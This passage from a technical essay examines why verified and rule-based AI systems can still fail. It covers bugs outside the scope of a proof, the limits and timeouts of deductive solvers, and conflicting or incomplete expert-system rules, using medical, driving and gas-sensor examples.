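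Another bug in Verdi closely resembles the muddy radar case. A server that restarts after a crash looks for a "snapshot" file, which holds its earlier state. If the operating system failed to open the file, perhaps because too many files were open, the server treated the file as missing. It could then return results as if nothing had happened before the crash.

In both specification bugs, the specification did not state what someone wanted. In one of Chapar's example programs, a test was supposed to confirm that a photo was available once the post about it had appeared, but it repeated a condition the program had just checked, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed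 verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. Whether the omission is a bug depends on what users expect, which a proof cannot establish.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. The counts also don't show how often the systems would fail in use. The bugs' locations are more informative, because all 16 were in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the code that users had to trust. Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16. They designed it around those bugs, so it would probably do less well on a new system, but it shows that engineers can test many such assumptions once they know where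 to look.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a similar pattern of faults. In tests that ended in 2011, researchers fed randomly generated programs to eleven C compilers and found bugs in all of them. Six of the CompCert bugs produced wrong code and were in the front end, the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the oversized numbers. The researchers found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which the proof covered, in about six years of processor time, although they found bugs in that part of every other compiler.

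A proof can nearly eliminate errors in the part of a program it covers, and the remaining errors are in the premises and the parts it doesn't cover. The premises in these programs were about networks, disks and processors, which people designed and described in manuals. There are no such manuals for patients or traffic, so there is little reason to expect rules about them to be more reliable.

### What proof can establish about the world

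Computer scientists argued bitterly in the late 1980s about what such proofs meant. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer claimed in *Communications of the ACM* that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in principle. He reasoned that deduction can settle the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and only experience can show what a physical process will do.

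Fetzer's critics replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that he had misrepresented the field, whose purpose was never to give an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, likewise thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing completely. But McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft written in response to the dispute, does describe the goal as eliminating the need to test programs on particular cases. He did not promise certainty either, and lists the ways a verified program can still go wrong, including a broken machine, a manual that misdescribes it, and a specification that isn't what the customer wanted.

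McCarthy more usefully distinguishes two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that directs aircraft landings. The first kind relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, the program must clear an aircraft to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether it does this is a purely mathematical question. The second kind requires that the aircraft land safely, which depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft, and the absence of any aircraft that isn't using the system. With a mathematical theory of all these things, someone could prove that the program lands the aircraft safely, and the proof would be as good as the theory. In his view, verification is then a branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as any other.

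Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so he and McCarthy disagreed less about logic than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagreed more about how much a proof is worth when it depends on a theory of the world. Evidence from verified software supports McCarthy on the value of proofs, which removed the errors that are hardest to find by testing. It also supports Fetzer's warning, because the systems still crashed when the network or the disk behaved in ways their developers had not assumed.

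McCarthy's list also suggests the best defense of symbolic AI, which is that its assumptions are written down. His assumptions about pilots and radios may be false, but a pilot or a radio engineer can read and dispute them. When a driving rule turns out to be wrong, engineers can find it, correct it, and look for every conclusion that depended on it. They can seldom do the same for an assumption that a neural network has learned from its training examples.

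Engineers can also monitor premises while a system is running, which can reveal a false premise before anyone is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that show whether a claim in an assurance case holds. If the case assumes that a car keeps one metre away from pedestrians, the car can record every time it comes closer. Frequent violations by one car may be due to dirty sensors, but frequent violations across the whole fleet suggest that the safety argument is wrong.

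The reply applies only to assumptions that somebody has written down. Nobody at Thule could have reviewed or monitored a premise about the moon, because the designers hadn't thought of one. Monitoring also requires a way to observe whether the premise holds. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is not always possible for perception, where the system has no independent knowledge of the world to check its sensors against. A car can compare its radar with a camera, but fog or glare may make the camera's output wrong, so the camera's accuracy is another premise that could be false.

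## What happens when deduction runs out of time?

A faultless engine working from true premises still has to finish. The most direct way to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of yes-or-no statements is to build a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, and check each row. Each extra variable doubles the number of rows. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would take about 36 years with 60 variables and about 37,000 years with 70.

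SAT solvers skip most of the truth table because one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of rows. How often they can do this depends partly on the language used to write the rules.

### What mathematicians have proved

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook proved that propositional satisfiability, the problem a SAT solver answers, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence, such as a satisfying assignment, that a program can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would give one for every other problem in NP, including many in scheduling and design for which decades of research have found no such method.

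Most researchers therefore believe that no such method exists and that the worst cases take exponential time, but nobody has proved either. Bloomfield and Rushby write that deduction generally requires exponential time "or worse". For yes-or-no statements, the exponential claim is a widely held conjecture about worst cases.

Some particular methods have been proved to need exponential time on certain problems. Resolution is a rule that derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". Resolution steps can derive every clause that a basic SAT solver of the kind described earlier learns. Armin Haken showed in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only n holes, grows exponentially with n. A child can see that the principle is true, and the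 formula for ten pigeons and nine holes has just 90 variables and 415 clauses.

A solver can get around Haken's result by reasoning about symmetry. The pigeons are interchangeable, so the solver can assume that the first pigeon sits in the first hole without changing the answer, then keep removing symmetry in the same way. The winner of the main track at the 2026 SAT Competition paired an ordinary solver with a symmetry-breaking tool.

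Arithmetic can be harder. Presburger arithmetic contains statements about whole numbers that use addition, comparison, "for all" and "there exists", but no multiplication of one variable by another. A program can decide whether any such statement is true, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such program, including any not yet written, needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a fixed constant. If c were 1, the bound would be about four billion steps at length 5 and about 18 billion billion at length 6.

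Proof search in first-order logic has no fixed time limit. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows from the premises, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can tell these two situations apart in every case, which is why logicians call first-order validity "semi-decidable". If a prover has run for a week without finding a proof, its user cannot infer from the wait alone that the conclusion doesn't follow.

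### Rules that are always fast

An important class of rules, called Horn rules, avoids these difficulties. A Horn rule states that if certain things all hold, then one further thing holds. It has no "or" in its conclusion and no "not" among its conditions, although it may conclude that something is false, as Rule 4 of the braking example does. William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Testing the Satisfiability of Propositional Horn Formulae* (1984) that a program can test a set of such rules for consistency in time proportional to their total length.

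Each rule has a counter of its unmet conditions. In the braking example, the counter starts at one for Rules 1 and 3 and at two for Rule 2.

1. The fact "the radar reports an object" takes Rule 1 to zero, so the engine adds "there is an obstacle ahead".
2. The fact that the object is nearer than the stopping distance takes Rule 2 from two to one, and the new statement about the obstacle takes it to zero. The engine adds "a collision threatens".
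3. This takes Rule 3 to zero, and the engine adds "brake hard".

The engine keeps a list of the rules that mention each statement, so it crosses off each condition at most once, without rereading the whole rule base. A rule base with a million conditions needs about a million small steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in under a second. Many expert-system rules have roughly this form, so the exponential worst case does not apply to them.

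Rule 5 is a Horn rule, and so falls under the exception, only if "the radar reports no object" is a separate statement that the sensors supply. If it is just the denial of "the radar reports an object", the rule means "the radar reports an object, or hold the present speed", which is not a Horn rule because it joins two positive statements with "or".

Dowling and Gallier's result also covers only rules about fixed statements. A rule about "any vehicle" stands for one rule per vehicle, and a rule that relates four road users has 6.25 million versions when 50 are in view. Expressions such as "the vehicle behind X" make the number of versions infinite. A forward run on the rule "if X is a vehicle, then the vehicle behind X is a vehicle" never stops.

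Rules that give quick answers can still be slow to analyse. Alglave and Cousot ask when a designer can merge two statements without changing what the rules establish about certain chosen claims, whatever the starting facts. Checking this takes polynomial time if every rule has a single premise, but two premises per rule are enough to make it as hard as showing that a propositional formula is unsatisfiable.

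### What a fast language leaves out

A designer can thus gain speed by restricting the language, but the language can then express less. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described this tradeoff in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1985). A language becomes more expressive largely by letting its users leave things open, and the reasoner may then have to consider each possibility separately. A simple database is fast because it holds only definite facts. It can record that the object ahead is a lorry, or that it is a bridge, but it can't record "the object is either a lorry or a bridge". Every independent "or" can double the number of cases, so twenty of them can give more than a million.

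A small addition to a language can make deduction much harder. Brachman and Levesque studied a language for describing classes, such as "people all of whose children are doctors", and how hard it is to decide whether one class must include another. A program can decide this in polynomial time. If the language also lets users narrow the relation, as in "people all of whose female children are doctors", the problem becomes at least as hard as propositional deduction.

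Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that such restrictions leave out definitions that many applications need, and that worst-case time is a poor guide to a system's usefulness. The first objection is more troubling for assurance, because a restriction that makes the engine faster can make its premises worse. A designer who gives up "or" to meet a deadline can't enter "lorry or bridge" and must enter "lorry", "bridge" or nothing. Either entry may be false, and entering nothing may leave a gap.

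### How solvers perform

Modern solvers provide plenty of support for Doyle and Patil's second point. The organisers of the yearly SAT Competition (2026) write that solvers now routinely handle many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago. Biere (2023) responded to a claim that the field had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. He ran 24 past winners, from competitions between 1992 and 2022, on the same problems and the same hardware, so better computers could not explain any difference between them. He concluded that solvers keep getting faster.

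Even the best SAT solvers fail to finish some problems in the time allowed. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver finished 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver finished 337 within 1,000 seconds. These figures understate how well solvers do on everyday work, because the organisers look for challenging problems and list 62 of the 400 as having no known answer.

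According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams, that year's winning sequential solver finished 276 problems. This need not be a decline, because the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed for anything from 300 to 600 problems. The team's own solver finished 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds each, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The larger machine had five times as much processor time for each problem and solved one more. Solving that many within one-fifth of the time limit would help a system with a deadline, but the result suggests that extra hardware is unlikely to solve a system's hardest cases.

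Results from the SMT solver competition, which allows twenty minutes per problem, show how much a problem's logical language affects whether a solver can finish it. In SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), whose problems concern equality and contain no "for all" or "there exists", the best solver finished all 3,821, using less than half a second of processor time on average. In *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), whose problems may contain both, the best solver finished 1,714 of 4,426 and ran out of time on the rest. In *Equality_MachineArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), which adds machine arithmetic, the best solver finished 5,168 of 8,931, ran out of time on 2,697, and ended without an answer on 1,066 for other reasons.

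Fischer and Rabin's bound applies to problems in whole-number arithmetic with "for all" and "there exists", yet the best solver in SMT-COMP (2025) finished 234 of 300 such problems. It averaged less than three seconds of processor time on the problems it finished, and failed to finish the other 66 in twenty minutes. An average running time is therefore nearly useless for predicting whether the next answer will arrive in time.

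Outside competitions, companies rely on solvers on an enormous scale. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, a 2022 paper by Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services, describes a tool that translates customers' access policies into logic and checks, for example, whether a policy would let strangers read private files. Use of the tool had grown from a thousand queries a day to a billion in five years. This is strong evidence that deduction can be practical when engineers choose the questions and the language carefully. But volume alone does not provide assurance, because at a billion queries a day, one late answer in a million would mean a thousand late answers daily.

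### Proofs that fail after a trivial change

A solver's running time also depends on details that don't affect the problem's meaning. *Sundance* (2026) notes that a developer's proof may fail because someone renamed a variable.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability using queries from two kinds of program-checking tool and from the SMT competition. They shuffled the order of the statements in each query, which cannot change the correct answer, and ran 60,000 versions on the solvers Z3 and cvc5 with a twenty-minute limit. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least their average, or if the solver finished a substantial share of the versions and ran out of time on a substantial share of the others.

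Among randomly chosen queries, at most 9% in any group were unstable. Among hard queries, which Evans and colleagues chose because at least one solver had run out of time on them, 1% to 29% were unstable, depending on the group. Some queries took almost no time in their best order, including one that took nearly sixteen minutes in its original order. Harder queries also tended to vary more relative to their average time. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for "unstable" is arbitrary, and much smaller variations would matter for a system with a deadline of a tenth of a second.

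*A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) traces one common cause to the way solvers handle "for all" statements. A solver cannot try every instance of "for every vehicle X, the vehicle behind X is a vehicle", so it tries the instances that match expressions already in the problem. Each instance can introduce a new expression, such as "the vehicle behind the vehicle behind X", which matches again. To make sure it stops, the solver counts how many generations of instances led to each expression and ignores those beyond a limit. In some leading solvers, the count can depend on the order of the steps. An instance the proof needs may then fall within the limit in one run and beyond it in another, changing the answer from "unsatisfiable" to "unknown". A more careful way of counting reduced such changes by 94% on a collection of queries known to be unstable.

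One might instead rewrite every query into a standard form, so that queries that differ only in names and order become identical. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) shows that an algorithm can do this, but that the problem is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. A faster, imperfect version of the rewriting works well in most cases, according to Evans and colleagues.

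In the studies of reordering and renaming, the usual harm is a late or missing answer rather than a wrong one. A timing test therefore applies only to the exact rule text and solver version that the engineers tested. If they later change names in the rule base, the proofs of its properties still hold in principle, but the old measurements may no longer predict whether the engine will meet its deadline.

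### When silence counts as "no"

An inference engine that stops at its deadline and reports "unknown" is still sound, but incomplete. The danger comes from how the rest of the system handles the missing answer.

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic and needs four seconds to clear the junction. Under its rules, an approaching vehicle is a hazard if it will arrive within four seconds. The designers add a policy that the car should proceed if its inference engine cannot derive a hazard. The engine needs 10 milliseconds to work out each vehicle's path and must answer within 50 milliseconds.

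On a quiet afternoon there are three vehicles. The engine checks them all in 30 milliseconds and derives no hazard, and the car turns safely. In the evening there are eight vehicles, and checking them all would take 80 milliseconds. At the deadline the engine has checked five and found no hazard, so the car pulls out in front of the sixth, a motorcycle three seconds away.

The sensors had detected the motorcycle, the hazard rule was true, and every inference the engine made was valid. But the policy refers to what the engine can derive, while the program tests what it has derived so far, and these are the same only if the search has finished. The failure is also most likely in heavy traffic, when the engine has the most to check and the car is most likely to meet a hazard. Tests on quiet roads would therefore underestimate how often it happens.

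This example gives a more exact meaning to Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that soundness depends on computing resources. The car relies on a longer argument than the one inside the engine:

> The engine has derived no hazard. If there were a hazard, the engine would have derived it.
> Therefore there is no hazard.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is true in the afternoon and false in the evening only because the computing time differs. On this reading Bloomfield and Rushby are right, although the engine is still sound.

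The engine itself can also be unsound. If a programmer lets Prolog count a timeout as a failure to prove P, the engine will derive "not P" in cases where a longer search would have proved P. In those cases, "not P" does not follow from the premises, even under the closed-world assumption.

The designers can avoid both problems by reversing the policy, so that the car proceeds only if the engine has checked every detected vehicle and established that the junction is clear:

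| Result at the deadline | Proceed if no hazard has been derived | Proceed only if the junction is proved clear |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard found | Wait | Wait |
| Search finished, no hazard | Proceed | Proceed |
| Search unfinished | Proceed | Wait |

Alglave and Cousot's general condition is that a sound guard accepts an observation only if every possible world that fits it passes the checks. With three vehicles unchecked, the engine has not ruled out the worlds in which one of them arrives too soon, so the guard must refuse. In their framework, too, an unsettled obligation justifies neither accepting a claim nor denying it.

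### What an unfinished search can support

An unfinished search can still be useful. Under ordinary rules, where new facts never remove a conclusion, everything the engine derived before it stopped follows from the premises. If the engine finds a hazard after 10 milliseconds, the car can act on it at once. The order of the search therefore matters. An engine that examines the nearest and fastest vehicles first will find most hazards early, but this doesn't prove that none remain.

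An engine can also answer a smaller question completely. "There is no hazard among these five vehicles" is a good conclusion as long as nobody shortens it to "there is no hazard". Bounded model checking, the source of some of Evans and colleagues' queries, deliberately sets limits of this kind. It checks whether a program can reach an error within a fixed number of steps, so a negative answer covers only those steps.

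Such a limited answer is sometimes all that a system needs. If a car can always stop safely within three seconds and makes a new decision every tenth of a second, it may be enough to show at each decision that the next few seconds are free of collisions. This replaces an open-ended deduction with a short one, but the designers must then justify the added assumption that the car can always stop safely, which depends on the brakes, the road and the traffic behind.

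Engineers can do slow deductions before the system goes into use. A solver may take all weekend to prove that a braking program meets its specification, but if the solver fails, the engineers lose only time. Once they have a certificate, how long it took no longer matters. The threat to safety comes mainly from deductions that the system must make while operating, using facts that did not exist beforehand.

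### Putting a bound on time

For those deductions, a correct answer that comes too late can be as harmful as a wrong one. An assurance case for the claim that a car will brake in time therefore needs a subclaim that the engine will answer within its share of the available time. Verifying the engine's logic does not establish this subclaim. Neither does a certificate, because it records a completed deduction and does not guarantee that the next one will finish.

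Checking a certificate also takes time. At the 2025 competition, Codel and colleagues gave solvers 5,000 seconds and checking tools 45,000, and they counted a problem as unsolved if the check ran out of time. They report that checking takes about as long as solving, except with LRAT certificates. SAtRes entered a version of its solver that checked its reasoning while solving, and it did significantly worse overall. That version also used different component solvers, so the checking may not explain the whole difference. If a car waits for a checked certificate before it moves, both solving and checking have to fit within the deadline.

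Solver runs need a memory limit too. In 2025 several runs crashed after allocating 20 gigabytes, although the announced limit was 30. The organisers found problems with reading some huge inputs and checking some large proofs.

Testing can support only a modest bound on how often answers are late. Suppose a system asks its engine ten questions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and any late answer would be catastrophic. The system would meet the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour only if at most one answer in 36 trillion were late, and a test record with no late answers cannot support a bound nearly that strict. Extrapolating from typical cases is especially risky because problems divide sharply into those the engine solves quickly and those it has no hope of solving in time.

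Engineers can make a stronger argument from the structure of the rules. If these are propositional Horn rules with a known total length, the engineers can calculate the largest number of steps and multiply it by the longest time a step can take on their hardware to get a worst-case running time. For rules about "any vehicle", they also have to limit the number of vehicles. A limit of 50 bounds the number of steps, but the engineers must also explain in the assurance case what happens when the sensors detect more than 50.

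If no acceptable bound exists, the system needs a safe response to a missing answer. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that halts when it fails. They also describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays within a certain part of the sky. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position and override the AI if it strays, however long the AI takes. The assurance case can then rely on this simpler check, and slow reasoning mostly makes the aircraft less useful.

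Waiting can also be harmful, though. A car that stops on a railway crossing because its prover has run out of time is in more danger than before. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. Even under the reversed policy at the junction, a car in heavy traffic may wait through one timeout after another until its passengers or the drivers behind lose patience, and the designers will be under pressure to let it go with fewer checks.

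## How can rules that are each reasonable be wrong together?

Rules that an expert would approve one by one may together lead an inference engine to opposite answers to the same question, or to no answer, even with unlimited time. Bloomfield and Rushby list both faults among the weaknesses of 1980s expert systems.

### A conflict that needs four rules

In 1988 Rushby illustrated such a conflict with rules made only of letters: "P or Q implies A", "Q or R implies B", "A implies D" and "B implies not D". With medical meanings in place of the letters, they might read:

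- Clots rule: If the patient is bedridden or has just had major surgery, then there is a risk of blood clots.
- Bleeding rule: If the patient has just had major surgery or has a stomach ulcer, then there is a risk of bleeding.
- Give rule: If there is a risk of blood clots, then give a blood thinner.
- Withhold rule: If there is a risk of bleeding, then do not give a blood thinner.

A patient who has just had major surgery has both risks. The engine therefore concludes from the Give rule that the patient should have a blood thinner, and from the Withhold rule that the patient should not.

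The Give and Withhold rules have opposite conclusions, but their conditions are different and many patients meet only one of them. To see the problem, a reader has to notice that the other two rules make surgery lead to both conditions. If we remove any one of the four rules, the conflict disappears. There are eight possible combinations of being bedridden, having had surgery and having an ulcer. Five of them produce contradictory advice, two produce a single answer, and a patient with none of the three gets no advice.

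A careful reader could find this conflict among four rules. But a hundred rules contain 4,950 pairs and nearly four million sets of four, so reading is a poor way to look for such conflicts. (A program can do better. The method that Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, describes can in principle find every potential contradiction among rules about yes-or-no statements, although the work becomes intractable in the worst case.)

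Adding a rule for patients with both risks, such as "If there is a risk of clots and a risk of bleeding, then call a specialist", doesn't resolve the conflict. Rushby's example contains a fifth rule of this form, "A and B implies T". In a simple forward run, new conclusions never remove old ones, so the engine now outputs advice to call a specialist, to give the blood thinner and to withhold it. Someone has to rewrite the Give and Withhold rules so that neither applies when the patient has both risks.

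Whether rules conflict can also depend on the input. Williamson and Dahl's *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations* calls a rule base inconsistent if some input that satisfies the stated constraints on what can occur leads to two conclusions that cannot both be true. In one of its examples, one chain of rules starts when a number exceeds 50 and another when it exceeds 100, and the chains end in opposite conclusions. The conflict appears only above 100, so a test with 60 would miss it.

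Rules can conflict even when their conclusions don't look like opposites. Zhang and Luqi (1999) give an example in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, where a patient is sent to the emergency room and the same patient is sent to the waiting room. Neither statement contains "not", so a program can't detect the conflict unless someone has specified that a patient can't be sent to both.

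### A gap at a single value

Rushby takes an example of a gap from the researchers Bellman and Walter. Their rules set a variable to "high", "medium" or "false" according to a whole-number reading and a yes-or-no condition. Suppose the variable is a gas warning, with "false" meaning no warning, and the condition is whether someone has calibrated the sensor today:

| Calibrated today? | Reading | Warning |
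|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35 or more | High |
| Yes | More than 10 and less than 35 | High |
| Yes | 10 or less | None |
| No | More than 20 | High |
| No | More than 6, up to 20 | Medium |
| No | Less than 6 | None |

None of these rules applies when the sensor is uncalibrated and the reading is exactly 6, even though the rules look sensible. A sharp limit suits a calibrated sensor, while an uncalibrated one needs a middle band for doubtful readings.

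Rushby notes that changing "less than 6" to "6 or less" would close the gap and calls this a plausible correction. Changing "more than 6" to "6 or more" would also close it, but a value of exactly 6 would then give a medium warning instead of none. The missing case can be found by logic alone, but choosing between these corrections requires knowledge of the gas.

The effect of the gap depends on the rest of the system. If another rule opens a door whenever the engine can't derive a warning, the missing answer has the same effect as "none". If the engine keeps each warning until a rule replaces it, the warning from the previous reading stays in force.

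A missing conclusion is a gap only if somebody needs it, so Zhang and Luqi define completeness relative to a set of relevant questions. Each question must have a definite yes or no answer. The blood-thinner rules give no advice about a patient with none of the three conditions. That is harmless if doctors take no advice to mean "no treatment needed", but it is a gap if the pharmacy requires an explicit answer.

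A rule base can also have a gap where a rule seems to cover the case. In one of Zhang and Luqi's examples, a rule answers the question but can never apply, because one of its conditions doesn't appear in any fact or in any other rule's conclusion. Definitions of completeness also vary. Williamson and Dahl call a rule base complete if every permitted value of a variable results from some input. The gas rules meet this definition because each of the three warnings results from some reading, even though the rules give no answer for a reading of 6.

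### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

Logicians call a set of statements inconsistent if they cannot all be true together. By this standard many conflicting rule bases are consistent, as Rushby shows with an example from Ginsberg. The formulas are "p implies q" and "p and r implies not q". Applied to the braking car, they become:

> If a collision threatens, then brake hard.
> If a collision threatens and the road is icy, then do not brake hard.

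Both statements are true whenever no collision threatens, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. They are therefore logically consistent, but as rules they conflict as soon as both conditions are among the facts.

Together, the driving rules imply that collisions never threaten on icy roads, because if one ever threatened there, the car would have to both brake hard and not brake hard. By the same reasoning, the four medical rules are consistent but imply that no patient has ever just had major surgery. Since there are such patients, at least one of the rules must be false, presumably because it has an exception that nobody wrote down.

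The contradiction appears in logic only once someone adds the facts of a case. According to Zhang and Luqi, the rules cause the inconsistency and the facts expose it. A rule base that is consistent with today's facts may not stay consistent, so its designers have to consider every set of facts that could legitimately arise. Those possible sets can also change, for instance when a hospital opens a surgical ward.

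Rushby complained in 1988 that none of the existing tests for consistency and completeness had a formal definition of what it tested for. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems.

### Everything follows from a contradiction

In classical logic a contradiction does not stay within the subject where it arose. Take the surgery patient, and any unrelated statement, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin":

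1. The patient should have a blood thinner. (This comes from the Give rule.)
2. Either the patient should have a blood thinner or the patient is allergic to penicillin. (If a statement is true, so is any "or" statement that includes it.)
3. The patient should not have a blood thinner. (This comes from the Withhold rule.)
4. Therefore the patient is allergic to penicillin. (One half of step 2 must be true, and step 3 rules out the other half.)

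The same steps prove that the patient is not allergic to penicillin, as well as every other statement and its negation. Logicians call this explosion. Every step is valid, so a sound procedure can take it.

If the rules and facts already contradict each other, a solver will answer "unsatisfiable" when the negation of any statement is added, so every statement seems to follow. The user can detect this explosion with one extra query that leaves out the negated statement. Paraconsistent logics avoid explosion by rejecting one of the steps, usually step 4.

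### When the last rule wins

Most rule-based expert systems worked differently. Many ran on production systems, which are engines that keep their current facts in a "working memory" and apply, or "fire", one rule at a time. When several rules qualify at once, a conflict-resolution strategy picks one. It might choose the rule listed first, the one that matches the newest fact or the one with the most specific conditions. Despite its name, the strategy only decides which rule fires next, and the competing rules need not contradict each other.

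In the engine that Zhang and Luqi describe, a rule that concludes "not D" deletes D from working memory, or does nothing if D isn't there. Working memory never stores "not D" itself. Suppose such an engine always fires the first rule in the list that qualifies and has not yet fired. The results for the surgery patient are:

| Step | Give rule listed before Withhold rule | Withhold rule listed before Give rule |
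|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clots rule adds "risk of clots" | Clots rule adds "risk of clots" |
| 2 | Bleeding rule adds "risk of bleeding" | Bleeding rule adds "risk of bleeding" |
| 3 | Give rule adds "give a blood thinner" | Withhold rule finds nothing to delete |
| 4 | Withhold rule deletes "give a blood thinner" | Give rule adds "give a blood thinner" |
| Result | No blood thinner | Blood thinner |

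The treatment depends on the order of two lines in a file. Working memory contains no contradiction in either run, so even a program that inspected it after every step would find nothing wrong. A doctor would see only one recommendation, with no indication of doubt.

If the engine gives priority to rules that match the newest fact, the order of the Give and Withhold rules no longer matters in this example, but the order of the Clots and Bleeding rules does. If the Clots rule comes first, the Give rule fires next, and the Withhold rule later deletes the recommendation. If the Bleeding rule comes first, the Withhold rule fires before there is a recommendation to delete, so the recommendation stands. Someone could therefore change the treatment by reordering two rules that don't mention it.

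A chain of rules can also delete the fact that started it. Zhang and Luqi give this pattern in letters, and four rules for a heating system could follow it. If the room is cold and the heater works, the heater runs. If the heater runs, the room warms up. If the room warms up, it is comfortable. If it is comfortable, it is not cold. Each rule is reasonable, but together they leave out the passage of time. The last rule deletes "the room is cold" from working memory, perhaps before the heater has produced any warmth, and disables every other rule that needed this fact.

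Conflict resolution can handle exceptions. If the engine prefers the rule with more specific conditions, it applies the rule about collisions on icy roads instead of the general rule about collisions, as was probably intended. But this doesn't settle the medical conflict, because neither "risk of clots" nor "risk of bleeding" is more specific than the other. A designer who judges bleeding to be the greater danger can still give the Withhold rule priority. That medical judgment is then stored in the engine's settings, where a doctor who reviews the rules may never see it.

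A reader therefore has to know the engine as well as the rules. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) disputed the common claim that one can understand a rule base without its engine. They studied a prototype of 104 rules for diagnosing faults in the jet-powered backpack that NASA astronauts used to move about in space. Every diagnostic rule tested at least two of about ten "state variables" that mainly recorded how far the procedure had got. Rushby and Crow concluded that nobody could understand the rules without following this hidden sequence of steps. They studied only one small demonstration system, which they did not consider AI in any meaningful sense, but they suspected that other "expert systems" at NASA were similar.

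Testing is also harder when the engine shows only one of several possible outcomes. In 1988 Rushby proposed a test mode that would make the engine explore every successful path instead of stopping at the first. Expert-system tools of the time had no such mode, though some let a tester rerun each case under different strategies. If the answers differed, the tester still had to decide whether each was acceptable, since some problems have more than one good solution.

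An engine that doesn't draw every conclusion may also miss a contradiction. *Implementing Integrity Constraints* points out that a system can hold inconsistent beliefs without detecting it, because it has not yet derived the statement that would contradict another. If the medical engine stops after the Give rule, it reports only a blood thinner.

### Can rules be added freely?

Supporters of expert systems often claimed that rules were modular, so people could add or delete one without changing the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1986) quotes the AI researcher Randall Davis's explanation. In an ordinary program, one procedure calls another by name, so deleting a procedure usually cripples the program. A rule fires when its conditions appear in working memory, not when another rule calls it, so Davis thought that many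 systems would still behave fairly reasonably as someone removed one rule after another.

Heckerman and Horvitz distinguish two ways in which rules can be modular. Rules are *syntactically* modular if people can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and the engine still runs. They are *semantically* modular if the change also leaves the other rules as correct as they were. Rules are syntactically modular by design. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that rules that hold with certainty, such as "parallel lines do not intersect", are also semantically modular, unless a new rule contradicts the old ones.

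That exception covers the medical conflict. If a hospital starts with only the Clots and Give rules, and someone later adds the Bleeding and Withhold rules with ulcer patients in mind, the engine runs as before, but surgery patients may now receive different treatment. The new rules do not make the Give rule false, because it always had an exception for patients who might bleed, but it may no longer determine the treatment, even though nobody has edited it.

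The freedom to add rules also makes mistakes harder to notice. If a programmer declares that a variable holds whole numbers and then puts text in it, many programming languages report the mismatch. Rushby observed that rule-based languages had so little redundancy of this sort that almost any set of syntactically correct rules could pass for a knowledge base.

Heckerman and Horvitz direct their main argument at uncertain rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford, attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each rule, to measure how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. Write CF(H, E, e) for the correct factor when evidence E bears on hypothesis H and the program already knows e. Since each rule has just one number, the method assumes that

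CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅),

where ∅ means that the program knows nothing else yet. In other words, a piece of evidence must always carry the same weight.

This assumption fails in a simple game. Someone holds one of three equally likely urns. Urn 1 contains one white ball and one black ball, Urn 2 contains only white balls, and Urn 3 contains only black balls. The person draws a ball, looks at it, puts it back and draws again. What certainty factor should the rule "If the ball is black, then it is Urn 1" have?

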